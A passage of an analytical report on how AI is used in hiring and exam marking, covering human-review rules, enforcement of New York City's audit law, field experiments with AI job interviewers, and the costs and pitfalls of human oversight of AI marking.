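California's regulations, which take effect on the same day, reward human review more directly. Zweifel-Keegan explains that they cover only systems that "substantially replace" human decisions. A system falls outside them if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A large employer can therefore have a person review every case in this way or accept further duties, such as letting applicants opt out of the automated system or appeal to a person. Those two duties do not apply to a tool that only assesses whether applicants can do the job, provided it works and does not unlawfully discriminate.

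Reviewing every case takes far more time than answering a few appeals. In the CV example from the previous section, full review reduced the time saved to 17 seconds per application. An employer with few appeals would do better to accept the extra duties, so the exemption may mainly attract employers whose recruiters already read every application.

AI companies also restrict their customers by contract. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025, for instance, barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in education and employment without human review. The company would struggle to enforce this, because it may see a request to rank 50 CVs but cannot tell whether a recruiter read them afterwards.

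Such terms can still affect who is legally responsible. Colorado exempts general chat tools if nobody markets or intends them for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids that use. A recruiter who ranks applicants with a chatbot anyway appears to lose the exemption, while the chatbot's maker can cite its policy.

### How many employers obeyed New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission and publish an audit, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). The audit compares outcomes by sex and race but does not test whether the tool finds good employees. The law does not require anyone to review individual applications. An audit costs about the same whether the tool screens 500 people or 50,000, so a large employer keeps nearly all the time the tool saves.

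Few employers have published an audit report. Researchers checked 267 employers and found 14 audit reports and 12 of the required notices, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. Metaxa and co-authors (2025) collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024, for a total of 116.

A missing audit does not prove a violation. The law applies only when the tool plays a predominant role in the decision, so employers can avoid it by having managers play that role, as the law firm Fisher Phillips points out. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer without an audit has no such tool, relies on this exception, or ignores the law.

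The published audits may also make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Most showed no bias by the rule of thumb that federal regulators use, although other research suggested that many hiring tools would fail it. The researchers suspected that employers were withholding bad results. An audit that shows discrimination could lead to a lawsuit, so a lawyer may advise an employer that breaking the audit law is less risky than publishing.

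Employers had little reason to fear New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law. State auditors called the enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They found 17 potential violations at 32 companies where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

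### Banning, declaring or allowing candidates' use

The simplest rule for candidates is a ban on AI, which most secondary teachers in England apply to the work they set. A ban is easy to announce but harder to enforce, because teachers have to decide what to do when an essay looks suspicious.

For students who care only about their marks, a ban works if the expected penalty outweighs the gain. If a chatbot would add five marks and the chance of being caught is 2%, the penalty has to be worse for the student than losing 250 marks. A school can set very high penalties, but it will also accuse some honest students, who would suffer the same penalties. Raising the chance of detection is usually fairer, but it takes staff time. Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* advises exam bodies to identify which assessments are most vulnerable, take reasonable steps to protect them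 and review whether those steps still work.

Schools can instead let students use AI and require them to declare it. The Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the main UK exam boards, tells students who use AI as a source to name the tool, keep a copy of their questions and its answers, and explain how they used them. This saves teachers some investigation, but only of students who comply. Students are more likely to declare their use honestly when the rules allow AI and declaring it carries no penalty, such as a lower mark.

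The University of Sydney tries to avoid most of this policing with what it calls a two-lane approach. In the first lane, students do supervised tasks, such as in-person exams or oral tests, and staff control whether students can use AI. In the second, students do open tasks, such as take-home assignments, and may use AI. The university relies on the supervised tasks to establish what students can do, so its staff do not have to prove who wrote each assignment.

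The weight given to each part of a course still matters. Suppose open tasks count for 60% of the course, and a student scores 85 on them with AI's help but 35 in the supervised exam. The overall mark is 65, so the student passes comfortably despite failing the only part they certainly did alone. The course needs a minimum mark for the supervised part to prevent this. Some work also doesn't fit well into either the open or the supervised lane. Nobody can watch a student write a dissertation for six months, though an examiner can question the student about it at the end.

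Another reason for employers to allow AI is that their staff will use it at work. Since 2025, the design software company Canva has expected candidates for some engineering jobs to use AI tools in technical interviews. The interviewer can then watch how a candidate breaks up a problem and whether they notice a mistake in the AI's code. But if the AI can solve the problem in one step, the interviewer learns very little about the candidate, so the employer needs harder problems and has to keep replacing them as AI improves. The employer can also reserve part of the interview for work without AI.

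### What a cover letter reveals when AI can write it

Employers traditionally learn something from a cover letter because people who know a field find it easier to write a good one. Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, work out when AI destroys this information and when it adds to it. In their model, the quality of a letter is

s = a + e_n + G·e_g + ε

where a is the applicant's effort, e_n is their expertise, e_g is the boost that AI gives to their letter, and ε is random noise. G is 1 if applicants can use AI and 0 if they cannot. The employer knows G and sees the letter, and has to estimate e_n.

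AI improves some applicants' letters more than others, and the employer cannot see how much each applicant gained. If everyone gained the same amount, the employer could subtract it and lose nothing. The result depends on the covariance between expertise and the gain from AI, which is positive if experts gain more than other people do.

The employer's average squared error is (1 − ρ²)·σ_n², where ρ is the correlation between expertise and the quality of the letter, and σ_n² is the variance of expertise. As an illustration, Cowgill and colleagues set the variance of the boost AI gives to letter quality to 2 and the other variances to 1. The error is then 0.5 without AI. It rises to 0.75 if applicants can use AI and the boost is unrelated to expertise. If experts gain much more, so that the covariance between the boost and expertise is 1, the error falls to 0.33, lower than without AI. AI helps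 the employer once the covariance exceeds about 0.62.

Cowgill and colleagues ran online experiments in spring and summer 2023 to find out which case is realistic. In the hiring half, people with experience in either data science or management consulting wrote a pitch for a job in each field, once as an expert and once as a non-expert. They first wrote without ChatGPT and could then use it to rewrite the pitch. In the other half, entrepreneurs pitched business ideas to investors. Across both halves, 343 people wrote pitches and 801 people with relevant experience evaluated them.

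Each evaluator read eight pitches and estimated the chance that the writer had real experience in the field. The researchers told them which writers had access to ChatGPT. Evaluators also rated each pitch from 1 to 5 and chose how much they would pay for further evidence, such as a background check. The results for both halves together were:

| | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the pitch | 2.83 | 2.91 |
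| Variance of the ratings | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| Average estimated chance that the writer is an expert | 45% | 45% |
| Average squared error of that estimate | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Amount the evaluator would pay for further evidence | $37.27 | $39.37 |

ChatGPT made it harder for evaluators to tell one writer from another, but they allowed for its effect on average and did not judge more writers to be experts. Cowgill and colleagues estimate that accuracy fell by 4% to 9%, depending on the measure. The 4% figure is the increase in evaluators' uncertainty, and the 9% figure comes from the logarithm of the squared error. The plain squared error rose by only about 1%, too little to distinguish from chance.

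The measures give different results because evaluators gave more cautious answers when writers had ChatGPT. The share of estimates that were almost exactly right fell from 22% to 19%, but the share that were badly wrong also fell, from 17% to 16%. Taking logarithms gives extra weight to the drop in almost exact estimates. AI seems to have made evaluators less sure, but the evidence that it made them less accurate is weaker.

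Even without ChatGPT, the evaluators were not very good at telling experts from non-experts. They put the chance that the writer was an expert above 60% for 36% of the experts and 32% of the non-experts. Half of the pitches came from experts, so an evaluator who answered "50%" every time would have had a squared error of 0.25, lower than the average evaluator's with or without ChatGPT. An employer that bans AI to protect the cover letter may therefore be protecting a poor test. But real employers also see a CV, and real applicants have more at stake than people paid about $12 an hour.

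ChatGPT helped non-experts more than experts in English-speaking countries (estimated covariance −0.034), but helped experts more in other countries (+0.056), where there is some evidence that this helped evaluators judge writers more accurately. One possible reason is that experts with limited English still know their field's technical terms and can guide the chatbot, unlike non-experts with limited English. A ban on AI could therefore make it harder for employers to recognise good applicants from those countries.

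The experiments used the 2023 version of ChatGPT. Current models can supply much more of the knowledge that non-experts lack, so the loss of information may now be larger.

These findings also suggest that disclosing AI use has limited value. Evaluators knew which writers could use ChatGPT but still found them harder to tell apart, because they did not know how much it had helped each person. A recruiter who sees a ticked "I used AI" box on an application form would have much the same problem.

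### Which rules anyone can enforce

Banning AI makes sense in tests of skills that people need to use without help, including checking an AI's answer. Allowing AI in every task would leave those skills untested and favour candidates who can pay for better tools.

An employer or school that bans AI but can't enforce the ban ends up rewarding people for breaking it, because honest candidates give up the help and the others keep it. Whether a ban is worthwhile therefore depends largely on whether anyone can detect a breach, and the same is true of the rules for institutions.

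| Rule | What would reveal a breach | Who could find it |
|---|---|---|
| AI may not be the sole marker | Marks with no record of an examiner's work | Exam body or Ofqual |
| Human review on request | Ignored requests, or reviews that took seconds | Applicant or attorney general |
| Published bias audit | No audit, and proof that the law covers the employer's tool | City inspectors |
| No AI in a supervised exam | A phone or a second browser window | Invigilator |
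| No AI in homework or cover letters | Little except the text itself | Rarely anyone |
| Declaration of AI use | Little except the text itself | Rarely anyone |

Institutions leave better evidence than candidates do. Colorado requires employers to keep records for three years, and an exam body can log who marked each script and for how long. A regulator can use these records to find reviews that never took place, but not to tell how carefully a reviewer read. New York's experience suggests that even missing documents go unnoticed when the regulator does not look for them.

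A ban on AI use by candidates is easier to enforce when their work is supervised. A school can ban AI in an exam hall and expect most students to comply. For unsupervised work, it has to rely on software that detects AI-written text, records of how the student worked, or trust. If none of these is good enough, allowing AI and giving the work less weight in the final grade does less harm than a ban that only honest students obey.

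An employer has even less reason to ban AI in cover letters, because it never sees applicants write them and can stop relying on them. When Cowgill and colleagues asked evaluators in the hiring setting what they would use instead, the most common preference was an interview. Interviewing every applicant takes far more time than reading their letters, unless software conducts the interviews.

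## Automated job interviews with human hiring decisions

PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm, has tried automated interviews on a large scale. It hires customer service staff in the Philippines for American and European companies, in jobs that pay about $280 to $435 a month. People leave these jobs so often that the firm is always recruiting, and it turns away few applicants before the interview. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) ran a field experiment with the firm, described in *Voice AI in Firms*, that randomly assigned each applicant to a human or AI interviewer. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions.

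### From the interview to the decision

The AI interviewer was a voice agent, a program that turns the applicant's speech into text, composes a reply with a language model and speaks it. It introduced itself as an AI and told applicants that a recruiter would make the hiring decision. The AI and the human interviewers followed the same guide of up to 14 topics, starting with practical matters such as where the applicant lived and which shifts they could work. Both could ask follow-up questions. A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes.

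Applicants who complete the interview take a 30-minute test of English and analytical skills. A recruiter then gets the transcript, the recording and the test scores, rates the interview from 1 to 3, and decides whether the applicant is good enough for an offer. Applicants interviewed by the AI never speak to a person before this decision, as Jabarian explains in Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?* (2025).

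A recruiter who conducts an interview already knows what the applicant said when evaluating it. After an AI interview, the recruiter has to learn this from the transcript or recording. Recruiters review every interview, so the review share in the net-saving formula is 100%, and the firm saves time only if reviewing an interview is quicker than conducting one.

### More offers and more people starting work

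The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, and 67,056 of them were eligible for the experiment. Of these, 13,396 applicants could choose their interviewer. Chance assigned the rest to the AI or a person:

| | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 40,103 | 13,557 |
| Received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Still employed a month later | 5.42% | 4.62% |

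The AI group received 12% more job offers per applicant, and 18% more of its applicants started work, or about ten more per 1,000 applicants. These differences are too large to put down to chance. Of the firm's recruiters, 61% had expected the AI's interviews to be of lower quality.

More offers alone would not show that the AI interviewed well, because recruiters may have been more lenient. At walk-in sites, where recruiters had to record their ratings, they gave the AI's interviews an average of 2.01 and their own 1.90. But if they had made offers to weaker applicants after AI interviews, a smaller share of those who accepted would probably have started the job. Among applicants who accepted an offer, 73% of those interviewed by the AI started, compared with 69% of those interviewed by a human.

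The evidence that the AI finds people who stay longer is weaker. Among applicants who accepted an offer, 60% of the AI group and 57% of the human group were still employed a month after starting. Jabarian told Chicago Booth Review that this showed the AI was doing something better during the interview. But among those who started work, about 82% of each group were still there a month later (2,172 of 2,653 and 626 of 763). The difference therefore arose before they started, when some people failed the client's checks or did not turn up for training. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* wrongly describes the difference as one among people who had accepted and started.

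A month is also a short time to judge an employee. In *Voice AI in Firms*, a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) still report 12% more offers, with gains in job starts and retention. They add that the people hired were no less productive. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the 2025 study. The researchers had registered the experiment in advance, and the firm had no part in the analysis.

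### Why the AI's interviews led to more offers

Jabarian and Henkel think the AI collected more useful information. Its interviews covered an average of 6.8 topics, against 5.5 in human interviews, partly because recruiters more often stopped early when an applicant did not meet a requirement, such as living close enough. Recruiters ended about 25% of their interviews this way, and the AI about 7%. Stopping early saves the recruiter time and loses little useful information. The AI and the recruiters differed less in how often they completed comprehensive interviews, which cover at least eight topics and open and close naturally. These made up 42% of the AI's interviews and 39% of the recruiters'.

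Applicants also had more back-and-forth with the AI and made fewer listening sounds such as "mm". In human interviews, recruiters were more likely to make offers to applicants who talked this way. These are only correlations, and the number of topics no longer predicted offers once the researchers accounted for test scores and other differences between applicants.

The revised paper puts more weight on consistency. PSG's 131 recruiters each interview a little differently, so an applicant's result depends partly on who calls. One AI asking everyone similar questions removes much of that variation.

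Some of the increase could also have come from the AI's ability to call at any hour, because the comparison includes everyone assigned to each group, whether or not they completed an interview. If the AI reached people whom recruiters would have missed, the firm gained a larger pool of applicants rather than better information about each one. However, technical failures disrupted 7% of the AI's interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to continue talking to an AI.

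Recruiters relied less on the AI's interviews than on their own. An increase of one standard deviation in the interview score went with a 10-point higher chance of an offer when a recruiter had conducted the interview, and a 7-point higher chance when the AI had. After AI interviews, recruiters gave somewhat more weight to the English test. This may be sensible, since a person who reads a transcript probably learns less than one who took part in the conversation. However, an employer without such a test might not get the same results.

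Given the choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI, and those who did had lower test scores on average. An employer that offers both kinds of interview therefore can't judge the AI by comparing the people who chose it with those who did not.

### The queue moved from interviewing to evaluation

The AI contacted applicants sooner, but they then waited longer for an offer. Jabarian and Henkel measured the time each stage took for people who applied remotely and went on to start work:

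| Stage | Median days, AI | Median days, human |
|---|---|---|
| Application to interview contact | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| Interview contact to offer | 6.69 | 2.58 |
| Offer to first day | 12 | 12 |
| Whole process | 22 | 19 |

The three-day difference in the length of the whole process is marginally significant (p = 0.06), but the evidence for a difference in the time from contact to offer is stronger. These figures come from the August 2025 version of the paper. The abstract of the 2026 revision gives no figures for time or cost.

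eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reported that recruiters needed about twice as long to review the AI's interviews. The experiment measured elapsed days, not working time. The 6.69 days include the interview itself, the wait for the applicant to take the test, the wait for a recruiter and the review, which may take only a few minutes.

A longer wait for human review does not show that each case takes more labour. Suppose an AI conducts 220 interviews a day and recruiters have time to review 200, at ten minutes each. After 20 working days, 400 interviews are waiting, and a new applicant waits two days for a review that still takes ten minutes. The employer would need about 67 hours of extra work to clear the backlog, and a little over three more hours of reviewing a day to prevent another.

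This kind of queue is less likely when recruiters do the interviews, because they can't do more than they have time for and can decide while the conversation is fresh. An AI can interview hundreds of people at once, so evaluation becomes the bottleneck, and adding more AI interviewers only makes the queue longer.

The delay matters to PSG because applicants often apply to several recruitment firms at once. Applicants accepted offers at similar rates, 92% after AI interviews and 94% after human ones. But those who took another job while waiting may never have received an offer, and the day counts exclude them because they cover only successful hires.

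### When an AI interview costs less

Jabarian and Henkel also estimate how many interviews an employer needs before the AI pays for itself. They assume a set-up fee of $10,000. If a human interview costs c_H and an AI interview costs c_AI, the break-even number is

n = 10,000 / (c_H − c_AI)

The cost of a human interview includes the interviewer's time and a share of supervision, training and office costs. It ranges from $2.48 in a low-wage country such as the Philippines to $6.37 in a high-wage one. The researchers set these figures at about two-thirds of the firm's own estimate to avoid exaggerating the benefit of AI. The lowest AI price, $1.30, combines a public price of 8 cents a minute for a 9.6-minute interview with an allowance for other expenses.

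The table gives their break-even numbers. The minutes in brackets are a further calculation, explained below.

| Cost of a human interview | AI at $1.30 | AI at $2.06 | AI at $3.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.48 | 8,475 (4.8 min) | 23,810 (1.7 min) | Never |
| $3.50 | 4,545 (6.3 min) | 6,944 (4.1 min) | 21,277 (1.3 min) |
| $6.37 | 1,972 (8.0 min) | 2,320 (6.8 min) | 2,994 (5.2 min) |

In the "never" case, the AI costs 55 cents more per interview than a recruiter, so no number of interviews can recover the fee.

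A recruiter who did not conduct the interview has to read or listen to it, and the estimates do not include any extra review time this takes. Evaluation time that is the same in both groups does not affect the saving, because the employer pays for it either way. The minutes in brackets are the extra review time per interview that would cancel the saving, assuming that a human interview takes ten minutes and that its whole cost is proportional to its length.

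The saving is small at Philippine wages. A ten-minute conversation has perhaps 1,500 words, which take about six minutes to read. Reading every transcript in full would cancel the saving even at the lowest AI price. Skimming each one in two minutes would keep more than half of the saving at that price, but none at $2.06. In a high-wage country, the AI would save money at the two lower prices even if a recruiter read every transcript in full.

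Jabarian and Henkel include crashes in a second version of the table. They assume that if an AI interview fails, the employer also pays for a human one, which adds the crash rate times the cost of a human interview (c_H) to the cost of each AI interview. They also assume that crashes fall to 5% after a year. Including crashes at that rate raises the highest break-even number from 23,810 to 33,333. At the 7% they observed, an employer in the Philippines paying $2.06 per AI interview would need about 40,600 to break even.

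Both versions also leave out the value of the additional hires, which would favour the AI. Without the set-up fee, and with one interview per application, human interviews at $2.48 each cost about $44 for each person who starts work, while AI interviews at $3.03 each cost about $46. Even in the "never" case, the AI is only slightly more expensive per starter, because more of the applicants it interviews go on to start.

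### What recruiters gain from an AI's report

Recruiters can work faster if they read a report instead of a transcript. On micro1, an online recruitment platform, an AI interviews software developers for 30 to 40 minutes and sets them a short coding task. It then produces a report that rates each skill as "Not Familiar", "Junior", "Mid-level" or "Senior". The report links to the transcript and the video, but recruiters usually don't open them. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested whether these reports lead to better shortlists. Two of the researchers are affiliated with micro1.

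To isolate the value of the AI's report, researchers randomly divided 1,108 applicants who had all completed the AI interview between two sets of recruiters. One set saw each applicant's CV and an automated score for it, while the other also saw the report. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone shortlisted without knowing which recruiters had chosen them. Of the applicants shortlisted with the report, 46% passed this interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. The difference is 17.5 percentage points, but because only 140 people were shortlisted, the standard error is 8.5 points and the real effect could plausibly be from about 1 to 34 points.

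Aka and colleagues also tried the AI interview in live recruitment for a junior developer job with 34,493 applicants. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from those invited to the AI interview and 35 from those who followed the usual process. Nineteen of the first 35 passed the final interview, compared with 12 of the second. This gain of 20 percentage points amounts to seven people and could be due to chance. The group invited to the AI interview was also nearly three times as large as the other, which made it easier to find 35 strong candidates. In one of the researchers' simulations, this difference in size alone produced a gain of 4.5 points.

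The report seems to help because CVs give too little information about what applicants can do. In the live recruitment, the AI rated 21% of those who completed its interview "Not Familiar" with at least one required skill they had listed. The figure was almost the same among 720 earlier candidates on the platform. An independent developer reviewed 60 of the interviews and agreed with the AI 96% of the time on whether the applicant had shown any knowledge of a skill. In all seven disagreements, the AI had rated the applicant too highly. The review did not test the finer distinction between "Junior" and "Mid-level", on which the platform's pass mark depends.

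The benefit was greatest for junior jobs. Aka and colleagues used past data to predict who would pass the final interview, and measured how often the prediction ranked a person who passed above one who failed. Adding the AI's ratings raised this rate from 62% to 79% for junior candidates, and from 78% to 86% for the rest. Recruiters can already learn a good deal about experienced candidates from their work history.

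The researchers estimate that the AI interview cut recruiters' work on the junior developer job from 160 hours to 82. They did not time the recruiters. They assumed that recruiters work through applications in batches of 200 until they fill 35 places, so a higher pass rate lets them stop sooner. The estimated saving therefore depends on the same seven people as the higher pass rate.

About 6,400 applicants completed the interview, spending roughly 4,170 hours in total, or 53 hours for each hour recruiters saved. Only 25% of those invited completed it, and in practice recruiters did not consider the others. Completing the interview may be a sign of motivation, since even applicants who completed it and failed were more likely to report a new job five months later than those who never did it (21% against 16%). But the requirement can also deter good applicants. Aka and colleagues cite an experiment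 with about 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs, in which requiring a recorded interview scored by AI cut the number who continued by about 53%. The most qualified applicants and women were the most likely to drop out.

### Whether the AI notices exaggeration

The developer interviews could expose false claims because the AI asked about each skill and followed up on the answers. In one-way interviews, applicants record answers to fixed questions and software may score the videos. Lakhiwal, of the University of Georgia, and colleagues studied hundreds of online job seekers in interviews of this kind, according to Melancon (2026), in *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?*

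Applicants who knew that an AI would evaluate them admitted to considerably more exaggeration than those who expected a person, and the researchers' analysis of the videos confirmed that they exaggerated more. The AI gave equally high scores to applicants who exaggerated and to those who honestly described the same qualifications. Human evaluators generally marked down applicants who exaggerated and gave their best ratings to those who seemed authentic.

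The difference in behaviour disappeared when the researchers told applicants which qualities the system rated and that it looked at facial expressions, the sentiment of their words and specific keywords. These applicants behaved as authentically as people who expected a human evaluator. Giving this explanation takes almost no staff time. It might also help some applicants tailor their behaviour to the software, although that did not happen in this experiment.

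PSG's applicants knew that a person would judge them, so they may have had less reason to exaggerate. Its recruiters could also listen to the recording if an answer seemed doubtful. A recruiter who sees only a score cannot do this, and in a one-way interview the software cannot ask for more detail. Employers that use AI to both conduct and score interviews therefore cannot expect PSG's results.

### Better information or less work

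The best-supported gain is in who gets hired. In PSG's large experiment, more applicants started work after AI interviews, probably because recruiters had fuller and more consistent information, though the AI's availability may also have helped. The micro1 experiments are much smaller, but their results are in the same direction, and the one in which every applicant had completed the interview links the gain to the report itself.

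The labour saving is less certain. The AI takes over the interviewing, but neither study measured how long recruiters spent on review. PSG could find out by logging how long recruiters keep each transcript or recording open. If each review takes six minutes, the firm is paying for better hires rather than saving money at Philippine wages. If it takes one minute, the firm saves money at the two lower AI prices, but recruiters may be basing their decisions largely on the test scores and a glance at the transcript.

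## AI marking with human oversight

Examiners who review an AI's marks have much the same problem as recruiters who review an AI's interviews, because neither did the original work. To judge a mark, the examiner has to go back to the script. How long this takes and how many mistakes the examiner notices depend partly on whether they read the script before or after seeing the AI's mark.

### Five ways to divide the work

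The table uses the earlier marking example, in which marking a script by hand takes 20 minutes and reviewing the AI's mark takes 12. A negative number means that staff spend longer than if one examiner marked every script by hand.

| Division of labour | Minutes saved per script | Errors most likely to get through |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts each mark and an examiner approves it | 5.8 | Wrong marks that look plausible |
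| Examiner and AI both mark, and the exam body averages the marks | −1, or 19 if the AI replaces a second examiner | Errors that both make |
| Examiner marks and AI checks | −2.2 | Errors that both make |
| AI marks and an examiner second-marks one script in five | 16.4 | Errors outside the sample |
| AI marks and people watch only the statistics | Almost 19 | Errors that cancel out |

Williamson expects "no efficiency gain" if a person reviews every AI mark. The example shows a gain only because it assumes that reviewing a mark is much quicker than marking the script.

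Developers' estimates rest on the same assumption. *Edhivo* (2026), a paper on a university marking platform of that name, estimates that marking a class of 30 takes 75 minutes with AI and 150 without. It assumes that a teacher needs 5 minutes to mark each student's work and 2.5 minutes to audit the AI's marking, so the assumptions alone produce the 50% saving. If each audit took 4 minutes, the teacher would save 30 minutes instead of 75. The saving also disappears when the AI's draft feedback is poor. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), a maths teacher welcomed the time saved but said of unsuitable feedback, "Otherwise I have to re-do it anyway."

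A reviewer who has seen the AI's mark may also give a mark closer to it, which psychologists call anchoring. If an essay is worth 30 marks out of 40, an examiner would probably notice an AI mark of 4 but might well accept one of 26.

Anchoring cannot happen if the examiner marks the script without seeing the AI's mark. The exam body can then average the two marks, which evens out some random errors, or ask a senior examiner to decide when the marks are far apart. Independent marking saves time only where AI replaces a second marker, for example at a university where two people mark every dissertation.

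AI can also act purely as a check, so that the examiner's mark stands unless the AI's is very different. If the marks differ that much on one script in ten, and a senior examiner spends 12 minutes on each of those, the check adds 2.2 minutes per script. An exam body that already has senior examiners re-mark one script in five spends 4 minutes per script on it, so switching to the AI check would save 1.8 minutes per script. The AI would also cover every script instead of a fifth of them. It could catch an examiner who missed a page or grew harsher during the day, and the exam body could retrain examiners whose marks often differ from the AI's.

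If AI marks every script and examiners second-mark a sample, the examiners correct only the errors in that sample. The sample is mainly useful for checking whether the AI's other marks are good enough. But if it reveals a serious fault that nobody can explain, the exam body may have to re-mark everything. For 1,000 scripts, AI marking with a one-in-five sample saves 273 hours, but re-marking the other 800 by hand takes 267. If someone finds the cause, the exam body can re-mark only the affected scripts, but Williamson points out that those students would then face slightly different standards from the rest.

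The choice of scripts for human review affects which errors people find. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends accepting the AI's mark when it gives full credit and having people grade mainly the partly correct or ambiguous answers. This protects students from harsh marking, but nobody would notice a wrong answer that received full marks.

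Before relying on a sample, the exam body also needs evidence that the AI can mark the questions in that paper. Williamson cites researchers who recommend testing the AI again for each exam, which requires people to mark some of the new answers by hand. The cost is much easier to justify for a popular GCSE than for a subject with a few hundred candidates.

In one design, people monitor only statistics, such as the average mark and the spread of marks on each question. They might notice a sudden change after a company updated its model without warning. They would not notice individual mistakes, and an AI that marked weak essays five marks too high and strong ones five too low could leave the average unchanged. Ofqual's ban on AI as the sole marker probably rules this design out for now.

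### The Jisc pilot

Jisc, a non-profit organisation that supports UK universities and colleges with technology, began a year-long pilot of AI marking in 2025. Staff and students at 38 institutions tried three tools made for education, Graide, Keath and TeacherMatic, according to Jisc's *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI*. A separate strand tested custom assistants built on general tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. Jisc left most decisions to the institutions but required a person to oversee any AI marking or feedback.

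Jisc's *Insights from the AI in Marking and Feedback Pilot* (2026) draws its evidence from community sessions, feedback forms and one-to-one conversations. These are good ways to find out what went wrong, but they do not measure how much time anyone saved.

Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* describes two problems that came up with human oversight. One was "unintentional steering", in which the AI's feedback influenced teachers who were supposed to review it critically. The other was that a teacher might glance at the essay and the feedback and click "next". Jisc at first took this for a lack of diligence but then saw some logic in it, since the tools were meant to reduce work and a teacher who checks everything thoroughly might as well not use them. Huang and colleagues' model predicts the same behaviour from a worker who finds checking not worth the effort.

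Tom Moule, who works on the pilot at Jisc, said in Times Higher Education's *AI marking trial ‘not looking to replace humans’* (2026) that more oversight would "eat into" the time AI saves. He thinks AI is "a long way off" from a regular role in summative assessment, where the mark counts towards a qualification. Jisc sees more promise in formative assessment, where students get feedback while they are still learning.

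Jisc proposes a remedy it calls dual marking. The teacher reads the work and makes notes before seeing the AI's draft feedback, then comments on that draft. The AI uses the notes and comments to write a second draft. The teacher concentrates on how well the work succeeds overall and on what stands out, while the AI goes through the marking criteria and writes detailed feedback.

This should reduce steering, because the teacher has already formed a view. But the teacher still reads everything, so dual marking can only save time on writing. If a teacher spends 12 minutes reading an essay and 8 writing comments, and dual marking cuts the writing to 3 minutes, they save 5 of the 20 minutes. An examiner who writes only a mark and a few ticks would save almost nothing. Dual marking therefore suits coursework feedback much better than public exams.

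Teachers may also use the saved time to give students more feedback. Moule suggested this in Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026), saying that AI could let academics "do more with the same". But more feedback is not always better. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a report on psychology essays at three UK universities, found that human markers wrote 100 to 200 words on average and AI wrote three to eight times as much. Some people in its focus groups did not want feedback that long. A teacher also needs about four minutes to read a 1,000-word comment before approving it.

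A US-style course can completely separate grading from writing feedback. In the experiment in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), 11 teaching assistants saw the AI's draft feedback only after they had finished grading. This prevented the AI from influencing those grades, but also from saving any grading time.

Graide learns from comments a teacher has already written and suggests them again for similar work, so the teacher only has to check that an old comment fits. This ought to be quicker than reviewing a new comment. Graide helps less with unusual answers, and it can repeat a teacher's early misjudgement across the class.

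### Comparing scripts instead of marking them

No More Marking, which sells an assessment system to schools, reports a much larger saving. Its system uses comparative judgement, in which a judge looks at two scripts and chooses the better one. After many such choices, software calculates a score for each script, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. In the usual statistical model, a script with score a beats one with score b with probability

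1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Judges can be people, AI or both. In No More Marking's *An AI marking case study*, an English teacher in Stratford-upon-Avon assessed magazine articles by 26 Year 9 pupils (aged 13 or 14). The company recommends ten judgements per script, with people making a tenth of them. The AI therefore made about 234 judgements and the teacher made 26, seeing every article twice. She took an average of 41.5 seconds per judgement, including recording a spoken comment on each article, so she finished in 18 minutes.

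The company advertises this as a cut "from four hours to twenty minutes". The four hours is an estimate. The former English teacher who wrote the case study judged that she would have needed that long to produce similar scores and feedback by traditional marking, or about nine minutes per article. The Stratford teacher had read drafts during the unit, and told the company that this made judging quicker. If she would otherwise have spent three minutes on each article, the system saved her an hour.

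The case study offers little evidence that the scores were right. The teacher agreed with the AI in 62% of her judgements, or about 16 of 26, and choosing at random would produce at least that much agreement about one time in six. No More Marking says that most of the disagreements were small because the pupils were of similar ability. This is plausible, since judges often disagree about nearly equal scripts, but it also means that the teacher's choices could not confirm the AI's ranking. The company also reports a reliability of 0.88 out of 1, but because the AI made nine-tenths of the judgements, this figure mostly measures how consistent the AI was with itself.

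This may be good enough for a classroom task, because a pupil who gets a slightly wrong score can discuss it with the teacher, who has at least looked at the article. The pupils said they could accept the AI's comments only if they knew their teacher agreed with the comments.

No More Marking's newer system, Double Marker, has a stronger check. The company piloted it in 14 secondary schools on mock GCSE English exams. AI first ranks all the scripts by comparative judgement. Teachers then mark a sample with the exam board's mark scheme, without seeing the AI's marks, and the software adjusts the AI's scale to fit theirs. If a teacher's marks are far from the AI's, a senior marker reviews them and makes the final decision.

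Teachers typically marked the equivalent of six or seven scripts each, about a fifth of the work for someone with a class of 30. Schools also had to print and scan barcoded booklets, which took one school a couple of hours for about 240 pupils. The teachers mark without seeing the AI's marks, so those marks cannot influence them, and the sample can show whether the AI is too harsh or too generous overall. The sample is less useful for correcting the AI's misjudgement of one pupil's unusual story, unless that story is in the sample.

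### Better agreement than between two examiners

The case for letting AI do more marking is that current models agree closely with examiners. Fox, Samra and Jung (2026) tested this in *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, using 32,534 answers by real students to 328 mock GCSE questions in English language, maths, biology, chemistry and physics. Two qualified examiners had marked each answer independently. About 15% of the answers included handwriting or drawing.

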